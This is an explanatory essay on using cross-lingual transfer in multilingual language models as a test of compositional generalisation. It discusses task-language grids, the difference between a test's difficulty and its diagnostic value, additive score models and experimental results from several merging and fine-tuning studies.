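# Cross-lingual transfer as a test of compositional generalisation in language models

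## The argument and the background it needs

In cross-lingual transfer, a language model uses a skill in one language that it learned in another. Suppose that engineers train a model to answer questions in English and to summarise articles in Thai, and then ask it to answer questions in Thai. The model has practised both the skill and the language, but never together. If it answers well, a natural explanation is that it combined two things it had learned separately. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, which means succeeding on a new combination of familiar parts.

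Transfer matters in practice because most languages have too little text for a model to develop strong abilities from that text alone. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) note in *Alignment without Transfer* that these languages depend on what models learn from English and a few other languages with plenty of text. Transfer is also now used to test composition. Researchers who study model merging, which combines several trained models into one, have suggested that a new language is a harder test than a new image style because languages differ in script, vocabulary and grammar.

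### From raw text to a task in one language

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that range from a single character to a whole word. Before training starts, engineers fix the list of tokens the model can use, called its vocabulary, and a program called a tokenizer splits all text into these tokens. A common English word is usually one token, but a Thai word may take several, because tokenizers built around languages with plenty of available text often give other languages too small a share of the vocabulary. At the start of training, each token is only an entry number. Nothing in these numbers connects the English word "question" with its Thai equivalent, so the model has to learn the connection from how people use the words.

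Most of that learning happens in pretraining, the first and most general stage. The language experiments behind the argument start from mT5, a multilingual model from Google. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020, *mT5*) pretrained it on web text in 101 languages, with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. They hid about 15% of the tokens, in runs of three on average, and trained the model to fill the gaps, over roughly a trillion tokens in all. A plain sample of the web would have included very little text in some languages, so they sampled each language L with probability proportional to |L|^0.3, where |L| is the number of examples in that language. A language with a thousandth as much text as English therefore still supplies about an eighth as many training examples.

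Engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of worked examples of a particular task, such as passages with questions and their correct answers. mT5 takes in text and produces text for every task, so to classify a sentence it writes the name of the class. The same model can therefore take on any of these tasks, in any of its languages, without new parts.

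In a typical transfer experiment, researchers fine-tune a multilingual model on a task in one language, the source language, and test it on the same task in another, the target language. Xue and colleagues call this "zero-shot" when the fine-tuning data are in English only. They contrast it with adding machine translations of the English data, and with fine-tuning on real examples in every target language. "Zero" refers to the number of labelled examples of the task in the target language, so the model may already have seen unlabelled text in that language. mT5, for example, was trained to fill gaps in Thai web pages before it was fine-tuned on English questions and answers. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe the experiment as testing how far the ability to solve a task is independent of the language of the labelled data.

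### The grid of tasks and languages

Tam, Kant and colleagues (2026) turned to languages for a different reason in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, which first appeared in September 2024. People often merge models in the hope of combining their abilities. The simplest method is to average the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, across separately fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Tam and colleagues wanted to know whether merging a copy that has learned skills A and B with one that has learned C and D produces a model that can do a task needing both A and C. To test this, they needed tasks that no copy had been trained on, but whose component skills had each been learned by one of the copies.

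A grid makes the idea concrete. Its rows are tasks and its columns are languages, so each cell is a task-language pair. This is one corner of the grid that they used:

| Task | English | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | **training pair** | held-out pair | held-out pair |
| Natural language inference | held-out pair | **training pair** | held-out pair |
| Summarisation | held-out pair | held-out pair | **training pair** |

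In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of mT5 on each training pair, merged the copies, and tested the merged model on the held-out pairs. Thai questions are the cell at the top right. There is a training pair in that cell's row, so fine-tuning covered the task in at least one language, and there is one in its column, so fine-tuning also covered Thai.

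That last feature separates the grid from the usual zero-shot experiment. If all the training pairs were in English, the Thai column would have none, and all the model's knowledge of Thai would have to come from pretraining. In the grid, the Thai summaries also give the model some practice in Thai. It is unclear how much this practice adds to the Thai the model already knew, and the amount affects how literally one can speak of two separately learned parts.

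The image experiments follow the same plan, with kinds of object in place of tasks and styles of image (visual domains) in place of languages. One copy of an image model learned to classify fruit in quick line drawings, and another learned to classify birds in photographs. Fruit in photographs was a held-out pair.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows.

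1. To succeed on a held-out pair, a model has to combine a skill it learned in one language with knowledge of another language.
2. Languages differ in script, vocabulary and grammar, and these differences block surface shortcuts, that is, patterns in the wording of the training examples that could carry a model through the test without any combining.
3. Visual domains share more surface structure with one another than languages do.

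Conclusion: carrying a skill to a held-out language is a harder test than carrying it to a held-out visual domain.

The argument above is pieced together from two parts of Tam and colleagues' paper. The first two premises expand on a remark about the experiment's design, where Tam and colleagues write that cross-lingual generalisation is "only possible through compositional generalization" because languages differ. The third premise and the conclusion come from their discussion of results. Most merged language models did worse on held-out pairs than the pretrained model, which did not happen in the image experiments, and they wrote that the discrepancy "could stem from" the greater difficulty of languages. They offered this as a possible explanation and did not test it in a separate experiment, for instance by changing only the script.

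Hupkes and colleagues sort research on generalisation into six types and list compositional, cross-lingual and cross-domain generalisation separately. On that scheme, a model could in principle transfer a task to Thai without recombining anything. Premise 1 rules this out, and it needs evidence because it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

The premise does work well as a plan for engineers. Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026), in *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, train a "language delta" on unlabelled text in, say, Swahili and a "task delta" on labelled English examples, a delta being the change that training makes to the parameters. They then build a model for the new pair by applying both changes to the pretrained parameters θ₀:

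θ(language, task) = θ₀ + f(Δ_language, Δ_task)

where f is a rule for combining the two, in the simplest version a weighted sum. Here the parts are separate because the engineers made them so. Ordinary fine-tuning on English questions gives no such guarantee. It may change the parameters in a way that ties answering questions to English, and then there is no free-standing skill to combine with anything.

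*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly for a free-standing skill. Two copies of the same model play games such as noughts and crosses against each other, with one reading the rules and the state of play in German, for example, and the other in English. The board and the legal moves are the same for both. If the model has equal access to one skill through both languages, the copies should win about equally often. A lopsided record means that language affects how well the model plays. The results do not depend on which facts the model knows, whereas a model may fail a quiz in Thai simply because it does not know the answers.

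A model fine-tuned on English questions might learn to answer "who" questions with the nearest capitalised phrase, which gets some answers right in English without much understanding. Testing the model in Thai blocks this shortcut, as premise 2 requires, because Thai has a different word for "who" and no capital letters. Other shortcuts still work. If a question asks for a number and the passage contains only one numeral in familiar digits, a model can copy it in any language. Far more shortcuts work between English and German, which share an alphabet and many similar words and are both in the full grid. Premise 2 is therefore better read as a matter of degree, stronger for some language pairs and tasks than for others.

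Premise 3 rests on an intuition. Tam and colleagues would expect a model that can classify drawings to classify clip art reasonably well, but they would not expect a model trained on English text to write Arabic. The comparison is somewhat uneven. It sets recognising images against writing text, and writing is harder than recognising in any medium. It also describes a model trained only on English, whereas mT5's pretraining included Arabic. A fairer comparison would take a model trained on both languages, teach it a task in one of them, and test whether switching to the other is a larger change than switching from drawings to clip art. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) builds on an approach that treats the source and target languages as two domains with a task in common. On that view, a new language and a new style of image are both changes of domain,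 and which change is larger has to be measured.

### A difficult test and a diagnostic one

The argument makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the cross-lingual test is difficult, meaning that models tend to do badly on it. The second is that the test is diagnostic, meaning that doing well on it is good evidence of composition. Premise 3 and the conclusion are about difficulty, while Premise 1 is about diagnosis. Premise 2 supports both claims, since blocking a shortcut makes a test harder to pass and a pass more informative. This may be why the two claims seem to go together.

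A little probability pulls them apart. Let C stand for "the model combines the skill and the language" and S for "the model succeeds on the held-out pair". Difficulty depends on P(S), the overall chance of success: the lower it is, the harder the test. The diagnostic value of a success depends on a ratio,

P(S | C) / P(S | not C),

which compares how often models succeed when they combine with how often they succeed when they do not. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds in favour of C by exactly this ratio.

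A test's difficulty does not determine how strong a pass is as evidence of composition. Suppose one model in ten passes a test, and models that compose pass no more often than the rest. The test is difficult, but a pass is no evidence of composition. A set of Thai questions might behave like this if its marking key had many wrong answers. Now suppose that nine in ten models that compose pass another test, but only one in a hundred of the others do. A pass multiplies the odds that a model composes by ninety. Yet if most models compose, most will pass, and people will call the test easy.

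If success is "only possible through" composition, then P(S | not C) is zero and a success is conclusive. Past language benchmarks give reason to doubt that any real test reaches zero. Hupkes and colleagues review studies in which models got natural language inference right after seeing only the second of the two sentences. The people who wrote the examples had left patterns in them, such as a tendency to use negation when they wanted a contradiction. Inference is one of the tasks in the grid. Suppose that a model learns this negation pattern from Arabic examples, and that pretraining has taught it which Thai words express negation. It could then score above chance on inference in Thai by combining its knowledge of Thai with a shortcut that has little to do with inference.

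The underlying worry is about what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The question first arose for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. One check is whether different tests of the same ability agree. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) applies this check to composition by testing whether eight ways of splitting four datasets rank six kinds of model alike. If two supposed tests of composition rank the same models differently, at least one of them is partly measuring something else, even if the models score poorly on both.

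A task can also be hard without anyone claiming that it is diagnostic. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks in constructed languages that were hard for models with strong results on established benchmarks, including one that scored 93.0% on a set of difficult school science questions. The paper attributes this gap to the established benchmarks, since for many of them it is unclear whether success requires the ability they are supposed to measure. However, it does not recommend its own, harder tasks as replacements.

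Failures need the same care. If three in ten models that combine can pass a test, and no other models can, then a pass establishes C, but a failure multiplies the odds of C by only 0.7, because most models that combine also fail. A merged model that cannot answer questions in Thai may not have combined the skill with the language, but it may also have weak Thai, have learned question answering poorly, or have lost some of both when the researchers averaged its parameters with those of other copies. Any of these could explain the low scores that prompted the difficulty claim.

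Pretraining complicates both readings. The grid keeps a held-out pair out of fine-tuning but doesn't control what the model saw before that. The web contains Thai pages with questions and answers, so a model may have seen the "new" combination before the experiment, and its success would then depend less on composition than it appears to. Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that training and test data can't be cleanly separated for today's large models. They still use English as the source language for two of their three benchmarks, reasoning that those two mainly test reasoning or conceptual knowledge.

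## What it means to combine a task and a language

Researchers first applied the idea of compositional generalisation to sentences. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", because they know the words and how word order affects meaning. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a theory of the mind has to explain why people who have one such ability also have the other. They doubted that connectionist systems, the forerunners of today's neural networks, could explain this. According to *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021), they claimed that connectionist systems are unlikely to generalise in this way because their architecture differs from the mind's.

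Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built SCAN to test the claim. A network learns to turn simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, and the network then has to carry out "jump twice". The networks they trained mostly failed. Daniel Keysers and colleagues built CFQ, in which a model has to turn English questions into database queries. They kept individual words and rules about equally common in training and test, but made the combinations as different as they could. More training data helps models handle the new combinations, but *-CFQ* (2020) reports that this remained a challenge at all training sizes.

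Hupkes and colleagues define the ability behind these tests as recombining elements learned earlier to map new inputs made of those elements to the correct outputs. In SCAN the elements are words, and the network receives each one as a separate symbol. A question in Thai has no separate symbol for "Thai", because every word of it is in Thai. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, nevertheless treat the two cases as one phenomenon, which covers new examples made of familiar features and new tasks made of familiar skills. Their example of a new task is dependency parsing in Guaraní, a South American language. Dependency parsing means marking which words in a sentence depend on which others. Nobody has annotated Guaraní sentences for this, so engineers have to train one part of the model on the language and another on parsing, then combine them.

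### Known tasks, known languages, new pairs

Let T be a set of tasks and L a set of languages. The full grid, T × L, contains every task-language pair. Researchers choose some of these pairs as training pairs, and S is the set of pairs they choose. A test on a pair outside S is a test of compositional generalisation, in the sense used from here on, if

- every task in T appears in at least one pair in S, and
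- every language in L appears in at least one pair in S.

A model generalises compositionally to the extent that it succeeds on such pairs. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, impose the same requirement on images that contain two shapes. They count the problem as compositional only if every shape appears somewhere in training, though not necessarily with every partner. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) defines success more strictly, requiring a model to match the true distribution of outputs exactly on a set larger than the one it trained on. No language model does that with summaries, so a graded definition is more useful here.

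The two conditions separate the test from three others that people also call transfer. The examples in this table assume the grid from the merging experiments, with mT5 as the model.

| Test | Example | Task in fine-tuning? | Language in fine-tuning? | Language in pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | Questions in Thai | yes | yes | yes |
| New task | Judging the tone of Thai reviews | no | yes | yes |
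| Language new to fine-tuning | Questions in Swahili | yes | no | yes |
| Language new to the model | Questions in Guaraní | yes | no | no |

Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments by the type of generalisation they test, their motive, how the data change between training and test, where the change comes from, and the stage of training at which it enters. They applied this scheme to 619 experiments in 449 papers. The first three tests in the table all involve a change between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The Guaraní test also involves a change between the pretraining data and the test data, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

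How the data change depends on which training pair is used for comparison. Compared with questions in English, questions in Thai have new inputs, but the rule that links a question to its answer stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues call this covariate shift. When the comparison is with summarisation in Thai, the inputs look familiar but the required output is different, since the model has to answer a question instead of summarising. This is label shift, and the usual remedy is to state the task in the input. A held-out pair therefore requires the model to apply the rule from one training pair to the kind of text it met in another.

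### Predicting a fourth score from three

Suppose that a model gets these scores out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 80 | 65 |
| Summarisation | 60 | ? |

The simplest guess is that each score is a starting level plus an effect of the task and an effect of the language:

score(task, language) = m + a(task) + b(language)

With English questions as the starting level, m = 80. Switching to summarisation lowers the score by 20 points, and switching to Thai lowers it by 15. Thai summaries should then score 80 − 20 − 15 = 45, a prediction that uses only the other three cells.

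Now suppose that the model actually scores 30. The formula needs another term, an interaction, which belongs to the pair and to neither of its parts:

score(task, language) = m + a(task) + b(language) + c(task, language)

Here c = −15 for Thai summaries, possibly because the model can copy a Thai answer out of the passage but has to write its own Thai sentences for a summary. The other three cells would not have revealed this problem. Held-out pairs are worth testing because three scores cannot determine four unknowns, so a researcher can only assume that c is zero and then check the fourth cell.

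The size of an interaction depends on the scale. If switching to Thai lowers the score by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed number of points, the predicted score is 60 × 65/80, or about 49. A score of 49 would therefore count as a small interaction when measured in points and as none when measured in proportions. Even a perfect prediction would not prove that the model handles task and language separately, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same four scores.

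### Nine unknowns and five scores

The language experiments in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* used five tasks and five languages, pairing each task with a different language for training. Three of these pairs are in the corner of the grid shown earlier. The other two were deciding whether a word has the same sense in two German sentences and deciding whether a Korean question is answerable from a passage. Tam and colleagues chose dissimilar tasks so that a model could not learn one task in a given language by practising a similar one.

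Even with no interactions, the additive formula has nine unknowns for a grid of this size: one starting level, four task effects and four language effects. Five training pairs give only five scores. The grid can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each task and each language, and a line for each training pair that joins its task to its language. In the two-by-two example, a path runs from summarisation to English, then to question answering, then to Thai. Alternately adding and subtracting the scores along this path gives 60 − 80 + 65 = 45, the same prediction as before. This works for any held-out pair whose task and language are joined by a path. To predict every held-out pair, the lines must connect all ten points, which takes at least nine lines.

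When each task is trained in a different language, no two of the five training pairs share a task or a language. Suppose that English questions score 80 and Thai summaries 50, and that these are the only training pairs. If task and language do not interact, the scores for Thai questions and English summaries must add up to 130. They could be 65 each, or 40 and 90, and the training scores fit both equally well. In a complete five-by-five grid, the average of the 20 held-out scores must likewise equal the average of the five training scores, but no individual held-out score is determined. Tam and colleagues could not find data for every pair, so in their grid even the average is not determined.

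### What pretraining adds

The missing information has to come from outside the training pairs. One possible source is inductive bias, the tendency of a network's design and training method to favour some solutions over others. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings with a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. When they gave it openings that break the pattern, such as "abaa", it still balanced the two letters 43.7% of the time. Two other versions, trained with additional helpful or misleading examples, fitted the original strings just as well but balanced the letters at very different rates. So a good fit to the training data did not determine how the model would behave on other strings.

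For mT5 the larger source is presumably pretraining, and the graph shows what it could contribute. If filling gaps in text counts as a sixth task, mT5's training on it in all five languages adds five lines and joins every language to one shared point. The graph then has eleven points and ten lines, the fewest lines that can connect that many points. If the model scores 70 at filling gaps in English and 55 in Thai, again with invented numbers, the prediction for Thai questions is 80 − 70 + 55 = 65.

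This calculation makes the strong assumption that Thai reduces the model's performance as much in question answering as in gap-filling. This is another form of premise 1, that the model can use its knowledge of Thai in any task. If the assumption holds, the ordinary experiment with fine-tuning only in English is as well connected as the merging grid, because English links all five tasks and gap-filling links all five languages. Guaraní would be isolated in either design. If pretraining also included Thai questions with answers, the model would have been trained on the held-out pair directly, so there would be nothing left to predict.

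### How well training has to cover the grid

The additive formula describes scores, but a neural network has to learn something far more complicated. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied when ordinary networks can learn it in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, whose published version has the more cautious title *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They started with M modules, each a grid of numbers, and built each task from a weighted sum of at most K of them. The sum sets the connections of a small network, and the task is to reproduce that network's output. A second network, the student, receives a description of the task and an input, and has to give the right output, even for tasks held out of its training.

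The number of possible tasks grows roughly as M to the power K, so a student that memorised each one would soon have to be very large. But Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for any error ε, there is a standard network with on the order of M/ε² neurons that reproduces every task in the family to within ε. With ε fixed, doubling the number of modules only doubles the size of the network. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network, or how many tasks the student must train on.

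In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, students generalised better as the number of training tasks and the size of the network grew, and the number of training tasks they needed rose more slowly than the total number of tasks. But this depended on how well the training tasks covered the modules and their combinations. With 16 modules, up to three to a task, generalisation suffered when one module never appeared in training or when the modules fell into groups that never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues point out that when groups never mix, two different sets of modules can produce identical training tasks but different held-out tasks, so no student can be sure of getting the held-out ones right. This is the problem of the two scores that add up to 130, in a much more complex setting. A few very rare modules also caused a noticeable drop in generalisation, though a few very common ones did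 no harm.

The merging grid is an extreme case of groups that never mix, since each group is one task and one language. But the students started from scratch, so the result shows what training pairs can achieve without pretraining. Redhardt and colleagues add that nobody knows the true modules for real data, so it is hard to say what good coverage would be.

One of their findings bears on the worry that a language is not a separate symbol. They described the tasks to the student in six ways, from a plain list of modules to a heavily scrambled code or a handful of worked examples. Large enough students generalised with all six, with R² between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. In students that generalised well, a simple linear formula could also identify a task's modules from the network's internal activity. So a network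 can separate the parts even when they are not visible in the input. The same kind of measurement also tracked, though less closely, how often four image generators managed to combine familiar things in one picture.

A connected set of training examples is not always enough. Wiedemer and colleagues trained a network to draw pairs of shapes, and during training one shape in each pair always stayed in a standard form. In a grid of all pairs, the training pairs fill one row and one column. In a five-by-five grid, these are nine cells joined into one graph. The network reached an R² of 0.95 on the pairs it had trained on, but −0.50 over the whole grid, much worse than guessing the average. A network with the rule for overlaying the shapes built in scored 0.95 over the whole grid. The ordinary network scored nearly as high when it trained on a random sample of all pairs. The nine cells therefore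 held enough information for a network that already had the rule, but the ordinary network did not learn the rule from them.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found a similar gap between what is possible and what networks learn. They proved that if a network represents an image as the sum of one vector for, say, shape and one for colour, then seeing each shape and each colour in two combinations is enough to classify all the rest, provided that the combinations seen form a connected graph. For five shapes and five colours, that is ten combinations, one more than the minimum. Networks trained from scratch developed this additive structure only when training covered more than about three quarters of the combinations. Quadrupling the number of images of the same few combinations still left accuracy 60 to 80% lower on new ones.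 Pretrained image models did better, but not perfectly, and they too improved with more varied combinations. The five training pairs of the merging grid make up a fifth of its cells, so a good result there would depend heavily on pretraining.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves a more hopeful theorem about tasks made of T steps, with D options for each step and so D^T tasks in all. Under its assumptions, training on not many more than D of these tasks is enough to generalise to the rest. However, the learner also gets worked examples of each new task, which a model tested on a held-out pair usually doesn't have.

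### A chess player with two languages

We can also test the definition on an imaginary person, Anna, who speaks German at home and English at work. An English-speaking colleague taught her chess, so chess in English is a training pair. She has used German for years, but never for chess, so both of the definition's conditions hold and chess in German is a held-out pair.

Suppose Anna visits a club in Berlin and wins a game without saying a word. She has succeeded on a new combination under the definition, even though the board looks the same in Berlin and she needed no German to win.

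Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found the same flaw in tests of language models. They trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting them or keeping only the vowels, and then tested the models on new sequences. Some new sequences always or often give the same result as a sequence from training. Models that learned only from final answers got roughly 70 to 80% right when every test sequence had such a counterpart, but close to zero when none did. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if it requires a new mapping from inputs to outputs, which Anna's silent game does not.

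Now suppose that a club member hands her a German chess column. It keeps mentioning the "Läufer", which in everyday German is a runner and in chess is the bishop. Anna may well be lost, even though she is good at both chess and German. She could not have learned the chess meaning from chess or everyday German alone. Her failure would be an interaction in the sense of the formula above, but it would be weak evidence about her ability to combine the two, since a glossary of six words might fix it.

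The definition fits best when Anna explains to her opponent, in ordinary German, why his last move will lose him the game, because this requires both her chess and her German. Her success would be weaker evidence that she can combine the two if she had once watched a chess tournament on German television, just as a model's success is weaker evidence if its pretraining data already contained the task in that language. Hupkes and colleagues remark that people typically do not excel at generalising across languages, so human performance is a doubtful standard here.

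Her case suggests a third condition, that answering correctly on the held-out pair has to depend on knowing the target language. Most Thai questions meet this condition because a model has to understand the Thai text to answer them, but questions that a model can answer by copying the only numeral in the passage do not.

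## How task-language pairs are held out and scored

A researcher with five tasks and five languages has 25 possible pairs and must choose which to train on and which to hold out for testing. That choice limits what a good score can show. Interpreting the score also requires a comparison, since 28 points out of 100 could be a failure or most of what any model would have achieved.

### Four ways to choose the gaps

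The most common design is the zero-shot experiment with training data in English only, which *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) describes as the standard set-up. It is easy to run because English has training data for almost any task, and it shows how well a model will serve people who write in another language, such as Thai. But if the score is lower in Thai than in English, the cause could be that the model is weak in Thai or that the skill it learned is tied to English. The fine-tuning data contains no other Thai task to help distinguish the two.

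In the merging grid, each task has its own language, so the model never sees the same task in two languages during fine-tuning. This makes the design strict, but it also makes failures hard to explain, because the training scores confound the effect of each language with that of its task.

A third option is to train on most task-language pairs and hold out a few scattered across the grid. Suppose a model summarises well in four other languages and does three other tasks well in Thai. If it fails at Thai summaries, it probably has trouble combining summarising with Thai, rather than a general weakness in either. However, researchers need labelled data for nearly every pair, which most languages don't have.

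Finally, researchers can leave a whole language or task out of fine-tuning. This helps show how much of it the model had already learned in pretraining, but it does not test composition by the definition used here, because fine-tuning covers only one of the two parts to be combined.

| Design | What fine-tuning covers | What a good held-out score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| English only | Every task, one language | The skill works outside the language of the training examples |
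| One language per task | Each task once, each language once | The model can combine the two without seeing any task cross languages |
| Scattered gaps | Most of the grid | The model can fill in a missing pair from related ones |
| Whole language or task missing | The grid without a column or row | Pretraining or related training supplied the missing part |

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) has a useful variation on the English-only design. The model trains on English examples of a task and on plain text in the target language, and training reduces the sum of two errors:

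L_total = L_lang + L_task

L_lang measures how badly the model predicts the plain text, and L_task how badly it does on the English examples, which cover maths, natural language inference and question answering. Fine-tuning therefore includes both the skill and the language but never together, and the researchers control how much text in the language the model trains on.

### Two tasks in 33 languages

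Ponti, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Space Factorization for Zero-Shot Learning across Tasks and Languages*, ran an early experiment on a grid of this kind. They paired 33 languages from 11 families with two tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, a model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In named entity recognition, it marks the names of people, places and organisations. They trained on half of the 66 pairs, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. For example, a model might learn to tag parts of speech in Wolof and find names in Vietnamese, and then be tested on finding names in Wolof.

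Every held-out language had to appear in training with the other task, so with only two tasks, each language contributed one training pair per round. In the graph from the previous section, this gives 35 points and 33 lines, in two separate pieces, one for each task. The training scores alone therefore could not determine the held-out scores, even if task and language never interacted. The link between the pieces had to come from pretraining, in this case multilingual BERT's pretraining on 104 languages.

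The researchers built the separation of task and language into the network. Their model learns a list of 100 numbers for each task, t, and another for each language, l. A second network g uses the two lists to generate the weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's representation of each word into a label:

W(task, language) = g(t, l)

To find names in Wolof, g takes the list for names and the list for Wolof, which it has never received together. (In the full version, g produces a range of plausible weights, so the model can also estimate its own uncertainty.)

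| Method | Tagging (accuracy) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier from the most similar training language | 42.8 | 74.2 |
| Classifier from English | 60.5 | 79.0 |
| One classifier per task, shared by all languages | 64.0 | 85.7 |
| Separate task and language parts | 65.0 | 86.3 |

F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed names and false ones. The separated model beats transfer from English by 4.5 points on tagging and 7.3 on names. For names, Ponti and colleagues gave the English classifier as many examples as all the training languages combined, so the amount of data doesn't explain that gain. The shared classifier, which has no language-specific parameters, is a more telling comparison, and it scores about one point below the separated model. Ponti and colleagues credit the extra point to their model's ability to separate and recombine the two kinds of knowledge. If they are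 right, building in that ability added about a point, and the rest of the success on held-out pairs was possible without it.

Their results also depended heavily on the training languages. In a smaller experiment with 11 languages, tagging accuracy was 72.4% when the training and test languages were as closely related as possible, and 53.3% when they were as different as possible. With 22 languages, it was 66.6% and 63.2% respectively. A held-out score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of training pairs. Scores for individual languages varied even more, from 12.6% in Guaraní, which BERT's pretraining did not include, to 86.7% in Galician.

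### A weight update for the task and another for the language

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Generalization across Languages and Tasks using Featurized Low-Rank Mixtures*, separate task and language throughout the model. Their method, FLix, extends a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

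W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If A has six columns and B has six rows, the two together contain only 12,000, so there is much less to train. Ordinary LoRA uses the same correction for every input. FLix learns one for each task and one for each language, and adds the two that apply:

W(task, language) = W₀ + A_task B_task + A_language B_language

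Suppose training includes question answering in French and semantic parsing in Bengali. (Semantic parsing turns a request into a structured command that a computer can carry out.) For a question in Bengali, FLix adds the question-answering correction to the Bengali correction. If a language has no correction of its own, FLix uses only the task correction. Adding the corrections does not necessarily add the abilities, even though the sum resembles the additive formula for scores, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights.

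Lin and colleagues tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2. They held out semantic parsing in nine languages, including Amharic, Tamil, Thai and Yoruba, and trained on it in eleven others. The nine languages still appeared in other tasks, such as translation. The paper reports that FLix gave exactly the right output for 42.6% of the held-out requests, against 28.4% for the better of two LoRA models.

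That gain of 14.2 points isn't safe to rely on. The nine FLix scores are identical, to the last decimal, to those the paper lists for a FLix model trained on semantic parsing in those languages. Two different models would almost never match on all nine scores, so 42.6% is more likely the score with training on the pairs than without it.

The LoRA scores don't have this problem, and they make a useful comparison. One LoRA model uses about as much computation as FLix and the other has as many trainable parameters, so they are called small and large here. These are their averages over the nine languages:

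| | Without parsing data in these languages | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA | 17.7 | 31.5 |
| Large LoRA | 28.4 | 43.4 |

Holding out the pairs lowered the models' scores by about 14 or 15 points, though the two sets of training data also differed in a few other ways. The large model still reached about two thirds of the score it got with full training. Its losses varied widely by language. Its score fell from 47.8 to 23.1 in Tamil but only from 50.4 to 42.8 in Belarusian, perhaps because the training data included parsing in Russian, a close relative of Belarusian.

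The model was not weak in Tamil overall. Lin and colleagues also held out Tamil from cross-lingual question answering, where the question and the passage are in different languages. The large LoRA model scored 79.8 on this pair, and a model trained on the task in Tamil and 25 other languages scored 78.5. Leaving out Tamil halved the score on one task and made no real difference on the other. This is an interaction, as described in the previous section, and a test with only one task would have missed it. FLix scored about a point higher than LoRA on the held-out question-answering pairs.

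### Whole tasks held out

Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, worked on a much larger scale and held out whole tasks. They fine-tuned mT5 and BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model whose developers chose 46 languages for its pretraining, on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The fine-tuning data was either in English only or included the same 46 languages. The multilingual versions are called mT0 and BLOOMZ. The tasks held out for testing were natural language inference, sentence completion, and coreference (working out what a word such as "it" refers to).

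Before fine-tuning, BLOOM scored close to chance on all three. English-only fine-tuning raised its score on multilingual sentence completion by more than half, even though the fine-tuning data included neither the task nor the languages. A general ability to follow instructions may have carried over.

The researchers also tested languages that were not used in fine-tuning. mT5's pretraining data included these languages, whereas BLOOM's developers did not intentionally include them in theirs, so the two models can be compared.

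| Test (chance score) | BLOOMZ, languages in fine-tuning | BLOOMZ, other languages | mT0, languages in fine-tuning | mT0, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (33) | 53.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| Cause and effect (50) | 72.5 | 54.3 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| Story endings (50) | 81.7 | 61.6 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Coreference (50) | 60.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

mT0 loses between zero and nine points, while BLOOMZ loses about twenty points on story endings and falls almost to chance on cause and effect. The two models differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that leaving a language out of fine-tuning reduces performance only slightly if pretraining covered it.

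BLOOMZ's 45.7% on inference is still well above chance for languages that were not supposed to be in its training data. Sutawika and colleagues searched a sample of BLOOM's pretraining data for an explanation and found traces of these languages. Thai made up 0.006% of the sample, which would be about 20 million tokens in the whole collection. They also tested whether a model could infer the answer from the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, without understanding either. In Thai, the average was 79.1 edits when the second sentence followed from the first, 81.5 when it contradicted it and 82.6 when it did neither. They judged these differences too small to account for the result, which rules out edit counts as a shortcut but not the negation pattern described earlier.

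Multilingual fine-tuning gave better results than English-only fine-tuning, but the multilingual collection also had more tasks and instructions. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (2025) keeps the training tasks fixed and changes only the number of languages. It converts each task into statements that a small multilingual model classifies as true or false. On tasks left out of training, English-only models reached 98.6% of the 25-language models' score on cause and effect, 95.1% on inference and 96.0% on story endings.

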